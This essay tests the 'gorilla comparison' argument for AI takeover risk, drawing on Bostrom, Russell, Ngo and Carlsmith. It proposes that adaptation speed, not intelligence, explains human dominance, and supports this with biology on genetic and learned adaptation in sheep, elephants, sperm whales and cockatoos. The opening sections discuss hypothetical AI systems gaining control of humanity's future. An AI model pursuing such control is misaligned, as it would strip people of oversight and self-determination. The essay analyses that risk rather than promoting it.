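# Speed of Adaptation in the Comparison of Humans and Animals with AI and Humans

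## The gorilla comparison and the idea of adaptation speed

The gorilla comparison is an argument that humans could lose control of their future to artificial intelligence (AI). Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people do about forests, hunting and conservation. Those who make the comparison fear that humans would become similarly dependent on machines if they built ones more capable than themselves. The strength of the argument depends on why humans gained such power over other animals. Most writers on AI risk credit human intelligence, but the reason may instead be that humans adapt faster. Animals adapt to new human threats mainly through slow genetic change, while humans can change their tools, habits and laws within years and sometimes within days. If speed explains human power, the comparison applies to AI only if AI adapts much faster than humans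 do.

### The argument and its premises

The best-known version of the gorilla comparison is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, Bostrom writes, "but we have cleverer brains", and the gorillas' fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later named this the "gorilla problem". He told the NZ Herald that the gorillas "have essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Muscle has little to do with humans' power over gorillas, since a silverback can lift up to 815 kilograms and a champion human weightlifter 263, according to an article in Information Matters.

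Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Humans largely decide what happens to gorillas, and gorillas have almost no say in what happens to humans.
2. Humans hold this position because they are more intelligent than gorillas.
3. Humans may build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
4. A large advantage in intelligence would do for those systems what it did for humans.
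5. So humanity's future could come to depend on what AI systems do.

The gorilla comparison by itself supports only a conclusion about dependence. A species can depend on another and do well, as some pets do, so predicting harm requires a further claim about what the AI systems would want. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes such a claim in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's.) Ngo calls the comparison the "second species argument" and defends it as four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own; those goals will by default conflict with what humans want; and such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. Ngo is most confident in the claim about intelligence, then the claim about control, and least confident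 that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals.

Even writers who take the risk seriously do not treat the comparison as a proof. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses a version with chimpanzees in place of gorillas and finds it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, Carlsmith points out, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A bigger difference, in Carlsmith's view, is that chimpanzees did not steer human evolution, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build AI. Bostrom similarly says that humans get the first move. Carlsmith bases the case for concern on a chain of six premises about incentives, goals and power, and uses the comparison only as background. In a later essay, Carlsmith still recommends the comparison as an intuition for anyone who has only two sentences to explain the risk.

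### What "more intelligent" leaves out

Premise 2 matters most here, but it is vaguer than it looks because this literature uses "intelligence" so broadly. Carlsmith uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating and cooperating, and adds that people exercise them with the culture and technology they inherit. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) similarly describes the standard view as crediting human success to general intelligence, understood to include language and cultural learning that builds up over time. With a definition this broad, premise 2 is hard to deny, but it does not identify which part of intelligence explains human success.

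*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) attributes the human advantage over other animals to what groups can do, since many species cooperate but none has gone as far as humans beyond what one individual can do. The individual brain alone probably does not explain the advantage. Carlsmith notes that in many places a lone person with no help and no education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee. Single mental skills are a poor guide too. Russell observes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees may have better short-term memory than humans, yet they still depend on human goodwill.

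Bostrom's fuller account already includes speed. In the opening chapter of the book, Bostrom describes how fairly minor changes in the brain let humans think abstractly, talk about complex things and pass information down the generations. Better technology followed, and populations became denser after people adopted farming. More people had more ideas, and ideas spread more easily between them, so growth sped up. Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy takes to double under each way of life: 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farmers and 6.3 years for industrial society.

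By Hanson's figures, economic growth became roughly 144 times faster in the step from farming to industry. Human brains could not have changed much in that time, so something other than raw brainpower must have determined the speed. Economic growth is only a rough measure of how quickly people can answer a threat, but the figures show that the same kind of brain can support very different speeds. In an earlier essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) called brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. Hanson's figures are hard to reconcile with that claim unless brain power means the combined power of many connected brains.

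Klotz objects to the idea that intelligence has proved its worth. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. This is a fair point about survival, but the gorilla comparison is about control, and a species can control another's fate and still die out early.

### The speed hypothesis

The speed hypothesis is a more specific replacement for premise 2. It needs one definition. The *response time* of a species or a group is the time from the appearance of a threat to the point where a working response is in general use. When two parties are in conflict, their *relative adaptation speed* is the ratio of their response times to each other's moves:

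relative adaptation speed of humans = animals' response time ÷ humans' response time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that animals need 500 years to evolve enough wariness to avoid a new kind of trap, and that hunters need five years to adjust when the animals change their habits. The ratio is 100, so the hunters could change their methods a hundred times before the animals evolve to avoid the first trap. By then, the hunters may well have stopped using it.

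The hypothesis is that humans came to control the fate of other animals because this ratio was far above 1. It follows that the gorilla comparison carries over to AI only if the corresponding ratio, human response time divided by AI response time, is also far above 1.

AI systems that adapted no faster than humans might still overpower them in some other way, but the gorillas' history would not be evidence for that. Faster AI systems would not be certain to win either, because humans design and train AI systems, and gorillas never had that kind of influence over humans.

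The hypothesis fits Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice better. A mouse generation takes months and a chimpanzee generation takes decades, so mice adapt faster genetically, and chimpanzees have no fast-growing technology to make up the difference. On this view, there is no reason to expect chimpanzees to rule over mice. The example offers mild support at most, because chimpanzees also have little to gain from controlling mice, and a single case fits many explanations.

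### One adaptation cycle, step by step

Response time is the total time taken by the steps of an *adaptation cycle*: noticing a threat, producing possible responses, selecting one that works, spreading it and putting it to use.

Take a street where foxes have started tearing open the rubbish bags. A week passes before anyone realises that it is foxes and that it will go on. One evening a resident thinks of three remedies: a brick on the lid of an old bin, a splash of vinegar, and a bin with a clip-down lid. Two weekly collections show that only the clip-down lid works. Word takes ten days to get round the street, and the shop takes four weeks to deliver enough bins. In days, that is

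7 + 1 + 14 + 10 + 28 = 60.

Thinking of the remedies took one day out of the sixty. A resident who thought a thousand times faster would have cut the total to about fifty-nine days. The residents would have to speed up the delivery or the testing to shorten the cycle by much.

The same arithmetic applies to a common argument about machine speed. Carlsmith, summarising Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while computer clocks reach about two billion cycles a second, a difference of around ten million times. This difference in processing speed most directly affects how fast a machine can produce candidate responses. In 2009, Bostrom listed another advantage, which affects how fast responses spread: each new copy of a machine mind can start out with everything its predecessors knew. Neither advantage is a measure of response time, since a machine may still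 have to wait for a test result or a delivery.

### Three ways of running the cycle

The foxes are now under threat too, because the clip-down lids have cut off their food. They could adapt through genetic change or through individual learning. Humans can also adapt through *social learning* (picking up behaviour from others instead of by one's own trial and error) that accumulates, with each generation adding to what it received. Researchers call the result *cumulative culture*.

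| Step | Genetic change | Individual learning | Social learning that accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | No animal has to notice anything; some die or go hungry and others do not | One animal senses the problem | One person senses it and warns others |
| Producing responses | Mutation and the reshuffling of genes | Trial and error | Trial and error, reasoning, and ideas from other people, living or dead |
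| Selecting | Animals with useful variants leave more offspring | Reward and punishment | People compare results and copy what works |
| Spreading | From parents to offspring only | None; the lesson dies with the learner | To anyone within reach, related or not |
| Putting to use | Offspring carry the response from birth | At once, by the learner | As soon as people can learn it or make it |

Russell, in *Human Compatible*, uses an example to show how learning speeds up evolution. The best behaviour for an animal is represented by a six-digit code, 472116. Evolution has to find all six digits if the animal acts purely on instinct, but only 472 if the animal can learn the rest during its life. There are a million six-digit codes and only a thousand three-digit ones, so the search across generations becomes far smaller, provided the animal survives long enough to learn. Biologists call this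 the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Russell adds that culture speeds up adaptation further, because a society protects its members while they learn and passes on information they would otherwise have to discover for themselves, which in this example would be the last three digits.

However, faster adaptation is not always better, because an animal learns whatever behaviour its internal rewards reinforce, and those rewards correspond only roughly to what helps it survive. Russell's example is the pygmy three-toed sloth, which lives on a small island off Panama. It appears to be addicted to a Valium-like substance in the mangrove leaves it eats, and it may be going extinct.

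### Capability, response time and range

People arguing about who would win a contest between humans and AI often conflate present capability, response time and range of responses. *Present capability* is what a party can do now. *Response time* is how long it needs to develop something new and bring it into general use. *Range of responses* is the set of answers it could produce given unlimited time.

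Foxes' ability to tear a plastic bag is a capability. Their response time is how long they take to get past a clip-down lid. Their range is what any fox could ever do, which may not include opening a padlocked steel container, even after a million years.

An organism can react quickly yet adapt only within a very narrow range. Russell describes how the gut bacterium *E. coli* swims for longer when it senses rising glucose and tumbles about when the glucose falls. But if every trail of glucose ended in a spot of poison, the bacterium would keep following the trails because, in Russell's words, "It never learns." A population of bacteria might evolve a solution that no single cell could produce. Any statement about range or response time must therefore specify whether the individual or the population is adapting.

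Capability and speed of adaptation are also hard to separate in practice, because adapting faster in the past leads to greater capability now. A hunter's rifle, for example, is the product of centuries of fairly quick improvements. Someone who saw only the hunt could not tell whether the hunter's advantage in weapons came from faster adaptation or a longer head start.

Speed of adaptation can be separated from range of responses by imagining that humans stopped changing how they hunt and clear forest, and that gorillas somehow held on for a hundred thousand years. If slowness was the gorillas' main problem, they should by then have evolved or learned a decent defence. If the problem was range, they would be about as helpless as before, because no generation of gorillas would invent a law against logging or a weapon to stop it. Humans already have a very wide range of responses, so if a narrow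 range is what undid the gorillas, humans would not obviously be in the same position against AI, even if it adapted faster.

Two questions remain. The first is whether humans prevailed over other animals because they adapted faster or because of something else, such as accumulated knowledge, cooperation or the "relentless drive to survive and thrive" that Ngo mentions. The second is whether humans or AI systems complete an adaptation cycle faster today, counting every step from noticing a threat to having a response in general use.

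## How fast animal populations change genetically

Genetic adaptation works through births and deaths, so it is naturally measured in generations. Biologists convert generations to years by multiplying by the *generation time*, the average age of parents when their offspring are born. Large apes have longer generation times than small birds, so the same rate of change per generation can be fast enough for the birds to keep up with their surroundings but leave the apes centuries behind.

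### Variation, selection and response

Take a herd of wild sheep in which hunters shoot the rams with the longest horns. The herd's horns can get shorter through genetic change only if rams differ in horn length, if the difference affects how many lambs they father, and if they pass some of it on through their genes. The *breeder's equation* combines these conditions:

R = h²S

S is the *selection differential*, the difference between a trait's average among the animals that become parents and its average across their whole generation. h² is the *heritability*, the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that offspring reliably inherit. R is the *response*, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

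Suppose that rams' horns average 60 cm, and that the rams left to breed after the hunting season average 55 cm, so the selection differential, S, is −5 cm. Pigeon, Festa-Bianchet and colleagues (2016), in *Intense selective hunting leads to artificial evolution in horn size*, estimated the heritability of horn length in bighorn rams at about 0.4, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.53. At 0.4, about 0.4 × 5 = 2 cm of the fathers' shortfall is genetic, and the rest comes from things lambs do not inherit, such as poor feeding. If ewes had gone through the same selection, the next generation's horns would be 2 cm shorter. But hunters here shoot only rams, and lambs get half their genes from their mothers, so the expected drop is 1 cm.

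### The fastest change a population can survive

Selection limits how fast a population can adapt, because it consists of animals dying or failing to breed, and a population can replace only so many of them. The breeder's equation doesn't include this limit, so under it stronger selection always brings faster change. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, calculated the limit for an environment that keeps changing in one direction. They call it the *critical rate of environmental change*, the fastest sustained change that a population can follow without dying out.

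In their model a trait has a best value, which moves steadily as the environment changes. The population starts out well adapted and then falls behind. The further it falls behind, the stronger the selection and the faster the population evolves, until it moves as fast as the best value but at a fixed distance behind it. That distance costs lives and offspring. If the cost is greater than the population's capacity to grow, the population shrinks until it is gone. The limit is

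critical rate = √(2 · r_max · γ ÷ T) × h²σ² ÷ |B − b|

Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon (2013), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation*, estimated every term for the great tits of Wytham Woods near Oxford, mostly from decades of nest records. The trait they studied is the date a female lays her first egg of the year. It matters because her chicks need to be in the nest during the short yearly peak in caterpillars, which comes earlier in warm springs.

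| Term | Meaning | Great tits | A larger value makes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_max | Yearly growth rate of a perfectly adapted population | 0.49 | Higher |
| γ | How sharply success falls as the trait departs from its best value | 0.0061 | Higher |
| T | Generation time | 1.81 years | Lower |
| h²σ² | Genetic variance: heritability times the total variance of the trait | 2.62 | Higher |
| B | How far the best value moves per degree of warming | 5.30 days earlier | Lower, if b stays the same |
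| b | How far each female shifts her own laying date per degree | 4.98 days earlier | Higher, until it reaches B |

With these values, the average laying date can trail the best date by about 17 days before the population starts to shrink. At that lag, genetic change moves the laying date by about 0.15 days a year, and faster change would take more deaths than the population can replace. Each degree of warming makes the best date 5.30 days earlier, but females already lay 4.98 days earlier per degree in response to a warm spring. That leaves 0.32 days per degree for genetic change, so the birds could keep up with 0.15 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.47 °C of warming a year.

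The females' adjustment is an example of *plasticity*, a change in an individual's body or behaviour in response to its surroundings, without genetic change. Without it, genetic change would have to supply all 5.30 days, and the limit would drop to 0.028 °C a year. Climate projections for the area under high emissions give warming of 0.030 °C a year. Allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, Vedder and colleagues put the probability that this warming would exceed the population's limit at 0.1% with plasticity and 60% without it.

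These limits may be too high. In *Evolutionary rescue from climate change*, Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy (2023) halve the formula's result for laying dates, because only females lay eggs and so selection acts on only one of the two parents. That would lower the limits for the Wytham birds to about 0.24 °C a year with plasticity and 0.014 °C without it. But plasticity has clearly helped great tits so far. *Phenological plasticity enables thermal homeostasis in a wild bird population* describes a population that kept breeding at much the same temperatures by moving its breeding 16.5 days earlier over six decades, while the climate warmed by almost 2 °C.

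However, plasticity requires senses and bodily machinery to detect a change and respond to it, and if these burden an animal enough, a moderate amount of plasticity is better than a lot. Chevin and colleagues also warn that biologists know little about plastic responses to conditions outside a species' usual range, which new human threats often create. Pelletier and Coltman (2018), in *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?*, report the argument that animals are unlikely to have ready-made responses to chemicals their ancestors never met. The same could be true of wire snares, although animals can learn to avoid hunters.

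Long generations and slow breeding both lower the limit, and they tend to occur together. Selection changes a population's genes only once per generation, so long generations mean fewer changes per century. Slow breeders also have fewer surplus young to lose. Chevin and colleagues note that r_max is roughly inversely proportional to generation time across species. By the formula, a species with generations twice as long can therefore follow change only about half as fast. For example, Vedder and colleagues' figures for 13 bird species can be used to predict the growth rate of a bird with a ten-year generation time. If that bird had the great tit's genetic variance and no plasticity, it could follow warming of only about 0.006 °C a year, a fifth of the great tit's limit.

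Harsher selection, which is set by γ, helps a population keep up with change, but only up to a point. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* explains that under weak selection a population ends up far from the best value before selection becomes strong enough to move it, and by then almost every animal is doing badly. Harsher selection keeps the population closer to the best value. Very harsh selection is harmful because it kills too many animals even when nothing is changing.

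### A general estimate from simulations

The formula gives a limit for one trait in one population. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) estimates a limit for animals in general from simulations of 120,000 populations of 1,000 animals each. The simulations used heritabilities, mutation rates and strengths of selection chosen to match measurements from real populations. Each population spent 10,000 generations in a stable environment. The best value of its trait then moved in one direction at a constant rate until the population died out or had lasted another 240,000 generations.

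About 5% of the simulated populations lasted. Half of all the populations were extinct within 141 generations, and that figure is optimistic because the simulation restored each population to full size after every generation in which any members survived. When Pagel and colleagues instead counted a population as lost once half its members died in a single generation, the median survival time fell to 47 generations.

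The survivors' trait changed by about 3% of a *standard deviation* per generation. (The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically are from the average.) The survivors had about twice the usual supply of new mutations, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 1.9%. A theoretical formula related to the one from Chevin and colleagues gave 2.2%. Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species can sustain at most 2–4% per generation. Earlier theorists had suggested a limit of around 10%, but said it might be as low as 1%.

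The median rate of change across all the simulated populations was 5.6% per generation, higher than among the survivors alone. Yet nearly all of the populations were falling further behind a best value that was moving even faster. A high rate of change is therefore poor evidence that a population is coping.

Pagel and colleagues compared their limit with 37 field studies of how animals have shifted their seasonal timing in a warming climate. All but one of the studies were on birds, and half ran for 29 years or longer. Twenty-five of the 37 populations were laying, arriving or nesting earlier, at a median rate of 2.2% of a standard deviation a year. With generations of two to four years, that is 4.4–8.8% of a standard deviation per generation.

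Pagel and colleagues describe this as agreement, but the match is loose. The measured rates are above the 2–4% band. They come down into it only because longer studies found slower change, with the trend levelling off at about 1% a year. Birds also adjust their laying dates through plasticity, as the great tits do. If most of the shift in these studies is plastic, the studies are a weak test of a limit on genetic change. The simulations also follow only a single trait, without plasticity or migration, and very large populations might adapt faster.

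### The gorilla case

At 3% per generation, a population needs about 33 generations to change by one standard deviation. Taking a gorilla generation as about 19 years, that is

33 × 19 ≈ 630 years.

At 4% per generation it would take 475 years, and at 2% it would take 950. At the older estimate of 10%, it would take 190 years. Lengthening or shortening the generation time by two years changes the main result by less than 70 years.

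One standard deviation is a noticeable change but not a dramatic one. Suppose gorillas vary in their wariness of people roughly as humans vary in height. After 630 years, the average gorilla would be warier than about five in six gorillas are today. After 1,260 years, it would be two standard deviations warier than today's average, but it might still step in a hidden snare, in which case evolution would not have produced a working response.

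The calculation also assumes favourable conditions. It gives the fastest change a typical population could sustain, which requires enough genetic variation in wariness and steady selection for greater wariness. Pagel and colleagues consider species with generations longer than about four years especially at risk from climate change, and the gorilla's generation time is nearly five times that.

Geffroy, Sadoul and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene*, combined studies of many species living in contact with humans and estimated how long their defences against predators took to reach their lowest level. It took about 30 generations in domesticated animals and about 90 in animals living in cities. For gorillas, that many generations would take around 570 and 1,700 years. The estimate is an imperfect guide for gorillas, because losing a burdensome defence is probably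 easier than building a new one, and Geffroy and colleagues think plasticity explains at least part of the change in cities. Still, it seems that a gorilla population would need at least centuries to change genetically in a trait like wariness.

### Change driven by hunting

Some wild populations have changed much faster than this under pressure from humans. Darimont, Carlson and colleagues (2009), in *Human predators outpace other agents of trait change in the wild*, found that across 40 harvested populations, body size and related traits had declined by almost 20% on average, and traits such as the age of first breeding had shifted by nearly 25%. These traits changed about four times as fast as in populations facing only natural pressures and, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Humans as Super-Predators*, 50% faster than under other human disturbances such as pollution. Most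 of the species were fish, and the only large mammals were caribou and bighorn sheep, so the average is weak evidence about animals that breed as slowly as gorillas.

The bighorn sheep of Ram Mountain in Alberta are one of the best-documented cases. Hunters there could legally shoot a ram once its horns reached four-fifths of a full curl, which most rams did at four to six years old. From then on, a ram had a 40% chance of dying each hunting season. Large horns help a ram win mates only after about age seven. Many rams with fast-growing horns therefore died before their horns could help them mate, and smaller-horned rams fathered more of the lambs.

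Pigeon and colleagues used a family tree of the herd to separate inherited differences in horn length from the effects of food, weather and crowding. Over 23 years of heavy hunting, or 3.3 sheep generations, the inherited part of horn length fell by about 2.6 cm. By their variance estimates, that is roughly 12% of a standard deviation per generation. This is about four times the rate that survivors in the simulations could sustain.

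Critics said an earlier analysis of the same herd confused genetic change with environmental effects and chance. Pigeon and colleagues designed their analysis to meet those objections, and still put the probability that chance alone produced the decline at 9.9%. That is too high to rule out chance, but other evidence also suggests that chance was not the only cause. The circumference of ewes' horns, which shares few genes with the length of rams' horns, did not decline.

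From 1996, hunters could shoot only rams with a full curl of horn, and the kill fell from 2.26 rams a year to 0.27. The genetic decline stopped, but horn length did not recover over the next 2.2 generations. The herd took 23 years to lose 2.6 cm of horn length, whereas people redefined a legal ram with one change to the regulations. That change happened to favour the sheep, but a lower minimum would have cancelled the advantage of short horns just as quickly.

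Ivory poaching caused a starker change in elephants. In *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants*, Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues (2021) studied Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, where poachers killed elephants for their tusks during the civil war of 1977 to 1992. The population collapsed, and tuskless elephants had a strong survival advantage. The way the survivors' families inherit tusklessness fits a single dominant variant on the X chromosome that kills males that carry it.

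One of the two suspected genes, AMELX, helps make tooth enamel, according to Popular Science's *Ivory poaching has triggered a surge in elephants born without tusks*. In women, faults in this gene and its neighbours can stop the upper lateral incisors, which roughly correspond to tusks, from growing. Campbell-Staton cautioned that the exact genetic basis in elephants is still uncertain.

If the inheritance does work this way, there is a limit to how far tusklessness can spread. A tuskless mother carries the variant on one of her two X chromosomes and passes it to half of her offspring, so half of her daughters are tuskless and half of her sons die. Even if every mother in the park were tuskless, half of the daughters would still be born with tusks, and the population would lose a quarter of its young. More time would not remove this limit unless a different mutation appeared, so the elephants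 are limited in the range of their responses as well as in their speed.

### Why short bursts can be faster

The sustainable limit applies to change that goes on indefinitely, so the sheep and the elephants do not refute it. A population can evolve faster for a while if it can survive the losses. The clearest example in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* is a drought that struck Darwin's finches. Their beak size rose by 0.66 standard deviations, about 20 times the 3% of a standard deviation per generation for Pagel and colleagues' survivors, but 85% of the birds died. A second drought like that soon afterwards might have wiped out the population.

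Laboratory breeders can keep up rapid change for longer because they remove this danger. Pagel and colleagues cite fruit flies that changed by about 20% of a standard deviation per generation for 75 to 90 generations. Such experiments typically discard 80–95% of each generation, and the breeders then bring the numbers back up, which nobody does for wild animals. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* calculates how fast a population could evolve if it were allowed to shrink over 50 generations, as long as 50 animals remained at the end. Large populations could evolve about 30% faster than the sustainable rate, but small ones would gain almost nothing.

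A burst of genetic change also depends on existing variation. The tuskless variant must have existed before the poachers came. The number of genes involved also matters, since a single gene with a large effect can spread much faster than hundreds of genes with small ones. Once selection has used up the helpful variants, further change can't happen until new mutations arise. This may partly explain why longer field studies find slower rates.

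### Changes that may not be genetic

Some of the fastest changes may involve little or no evolution. If a fishing fleet takes the biggest fish, the remaining fish are smaller on average partly because they are younger. The survivors may also grow or mature differently because they have more food and less competition. Pelletier and Coltman point out that the analysis of 40 harvested populations gave no evidence that the changes were genetic, although studies of particular fisheries and of trophy hunting suggest that some such changes are. Chevin, Collins and Lefèvre (2013), in *Phenotypic plasticity and evolutionary demographic responses to climate change*, likewise think that plasticity often contributes substantially to the faster change in places humans have altered.

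Ram Mountain has a detailed family tree, yet genetic change accounted for only about 9% of the variation in horn length among three-year-old rams there. Climate and crowding were among the other major causes. Few wild populations have such good records. Pelletier and Coltman cite a review of more than 1,600 records of trait change in species affected by urban growth, in which only 32% of the records had any information on whether the change was genetic. The fourfold speed-up under harvesting is therefore best read as a measure of trait change from all causes combined, and genetic change alone may well be slower.

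## How animals learn to deal with humans within a lifetime

Many animals can learn to respond to humans without genetic change, and some copy each other, so a useful response can spread through a population within a few years. In the nineteenth century, for example, sperm whales apparently learned to escape whalers in much less than one generation. Gorillas might need centuries to become warier through genetic change, but that is a poor guide to how fast animals respond in general. Learning works best, however, when the animals already have most of what the response requires, and they can lose within a few years what took them decades to learn.

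### Learning alone and learning from others

Social learning can happen through something that other animals have left behind, even if the learner never meets them. *On the interface between cultural transmission, phenotypic diversity, demography and the conservation ...* (Jesmer, Fugate and Kauffman, 2025) gives the example of migration trails that earlier generations have beaten into the ground.

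Animals learn quickly on their own when mistakes do them little harm. A fox that fails to open a bin can try again the next week, whereas a hunted animal may not survive its first mistake.

A quick change in behaviour can also be the wrong one. Brown bears in Sweden usually become more active by day in late summer and autumn, when they fatten up for hibernation. Leclerc, Zedrosser and colleagues (2019), in *Hunters select for behavioral traits in a large carnivore*, found that this trend stopped and even reversed once the hunting season opened. Yet the males that lived longest were more active during legal hunting hours, perhaps because an active bear gets away from the dogs sooner. The shift towards the night may therefore not have helped the bears.

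### Sperm whales and open-boat whalers

Nineteenth-century American whalers searched for sperm whales from sailing ships. When they sighted a group, they rowed towards it in small open boats and threw harpoons by hand. *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers* (Whitehead, Smith and Rendell, 2021) used digitised logbooks to measure how often this worked. The logbooks cover 77,749 days of searching in the North Pacific, and the crews sighted sperm whales on 2,405 of them. For each sighting, the researchers calculated how long it had been since whalers first saw sperm whales within 1,000 km of that spot.

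The number of whales harpooned per sighting day fell by about 58%, on a time scale of 2.4 years, and then levelled off. Whitehead and colleagues tested four explanations for the decline.

One explanation is that the first whalers to arrive were unusually skilled. If so, they should also have done better in other oceans, but they did not. Outside the North Pacific, whalers who had entered a North Pacific region within about four years of the first sighting there caught 0.80 whales per sighting day, compared with 0.77 for those who had entered five to nine years after it, a difference well within the margin of error.

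Killing the easiest targets first, such as sick whales or mothers defending calves, would also have lowered the whalers' success rate, but more slowly than the logbooks show. The best-fitting version of this explanation is also implausible, because whalers would have had to harpoon 2.2% of the whales every time they sighted them and the rest only 1.6% of the time.

The other two explanations involve learning. Female sperm whales and their young live in stable family units, and two units often travel together for a week or two. If units learned only from their own encounters, each would have to meet whalers before it could respond well. If they also learned from each other, a unit under attack for the first time could follow the lead of an experienced unit in the same group. In this second case, the share of groups that contain at least one experienced unit, T years after whaling begins, is

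1 − exp(−(g/u) · s · 365 · T)

Here s is the daily chance that whalers sight a given group, estimated at 0.000313. The average group has g = 21.75 whales and the average unit u = 10.5, so a typical group consists of g/u = 2.07 units. After 2.4 years, s · 365 · T comes to 0.274, which gives

own experience only: 1 − exp(−0.274) ≈ 24% of units

learning between units: 1 − exp(−2.07 × 0.274) ≈ 43% of groups

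The table compares the two learning models, using the success rates that Whitehead and colleagues fitted for experienced and inexperienced whales.

| | Units learn only from their own encounters | Units also learn from each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whales responding with experience after 2.4 years | 24% | 43% |
| Predicted fall in harpooning success after 2.4 years | 14% | 25% |
| Time until half of the eventual fall has happened | 6.1 years | 2.9 years |
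| Variation in the logbook figures explained | 28% | 40% |

Learning between units fits best, even when the researchers varied the group sizes, the sighting rate and the definition of a region, but this model still predicts a slower fall than the logbooks show. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that groups may have split up after an attack and joined other groups, which would have spread the experience faster. They also accept that the other three explanations combined could produce a steep fall. Part of the fall might come from how whalers counted sightings, since whales that fled at long range may have made themselves more visible, adding sightings of groups that nobody could catch.

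No one at the time recorded one unit copying another, so the evidence for social learning is the fit of the model and the whalers' accounts. Whalers wrote that the whales warned each other of danger, fled upwind and sometimes attacked the boats. Whitehead and colleagues think the simplest change may have been to give up an old defence. Sperm whales defend themselves against killer whales by gathering in slow groups at the surface and fighting back with their jaws and tails. This often works, but it helped whalers in rowing boats, who needed a slow target at the surface.

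If that is right, the whales only had to learn that a boat called for a different reaction from a killer whale, since they could already swim away and dive. This probably helps explain why they adapted so quickly. After the whalers' success rate fell, it stayed near its new, lower level. The whalers evidently found no quick way to counter the change, so for a while the whales seem to have adapted faster than the whalers.

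### When the whalers changed their technology

The next big change in whaling came in the 1860s and 1870s, when Norwegian whalers developed steam-powered catcher boats with guns that fired explosive harpoons. Industrial fleets later used engine-driven ships and harpoon guns against sperm whales. Fleeing upwind would have done little to help a whale escape these ships, and the guns had a much longer range than a harpoon thrown by hand.

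Because of intensive twentieth-century whaling, the world's sperm whale population is still less than half of what it was three generations ago, according to *Integrating cultural dimensions in sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) conservation* (Eguiguren, Avila and colleagues, 2025). Whatever the whales learned was not enough to protect them. This does not prove that they stopped learning, because even a good defence can fail if enough ships return often enough. Commercial whaling ended because of a human decision, the International Whaling Commission's moratorium of 1986. Recovery has been slow since then, partly because a female has only one calf every four to six years.

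### Cockatoos and household bins

In Sydney, researchers have followed both sides of a milder conflict, between people and sulphur-crested cockatoos, as it happened. The birds have learned to lift the lids of household bins and eat the food inside. They are exploiting an opportunity rather than escaping a threat, but in either case a new behaviour has to arise and spread.

Before 2018, residents had seen cockatoos open bins in only three suburbs, but by late 2019 they had seen it in 44. *Innovation and geographic spread of a complex foraging culture* (Klump, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tracked the spread with reports from 1,322 people in 478 suburbs. The behaviour mostly turned up next in suburbs within a cockatoo's normal range of places where it was already established, as expected if the birds were copying each other. Social learning carried it to an estimated 93.9% of the suburbs where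 it occurred (plausible range 86.5% to 97.3%). Cockatoos in the far north of Sydney seem to have invented it separately in late 2018.

The birds also developed local styles. A cockatoo opens a bin in five stages, and there are several ways to do each one. In videos of 160 successful openings, the methods differed more the farther apart the birds lived, even after allowing for each bird's personal habits.

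However, a behaviour can reach a suburb without most of the birds there mastering it. Of the 114 cockatoos the researchers could identify at Stanwell Park, nine opened bins and another 27 tried and failed. Almost all the successful birds were male, and higher-ranking males were more likely to succeed, either because they were stronger or because they could drive others off the bins. Other cockatoos can still benefit, since those nearby join in once a bin is open, as Klump explains in the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Battle of the bins*.

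*Is bin-opening in cockatoos leading to an innovation arms race with humans?* (Klump, Major and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 50 ways that residents responded by protecting their bins from cockatoos. Residents could not seal the lids, because a bin has to open when the garbage truck tips it over. Many put bricks or bottles of water on top, and cockatoos learned to push the lighter ones off. The ecologist John Martin, one of the researchers, reports in *An arms race over food waste* (2022) that weights bolted to the lid and properly working locks seemed to keep the birds out, while ropes and sticks had mixed results.

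Most residents had also copied their method from someone else, and 60% of those had got it from neighbours, according to Scientific American's *Cockatoos Work to Outsmart Humans in Escalating Garbage Bin Wars*. Residents most often changed methods because cockatoos had defeated the old one.

In 2022, the researchers did not yet know how quickly cockatoos overcame each new protection or how much they learned from each other, according to Live Science's *Tenacious 'trash parrots' locked in escalating 'arms race' with humans Down Under*. Antonio Osuna Mascaró, who studies tool use in cockatoos and did not take part in the research, told Audubon in *Wild Cockatoos and Humans Compete for a Rubbish Prize* that each bird was probably solving these problems alone. If every cockatoo has to work out for itself how to get past the brick, the population gains much less from each discovery.

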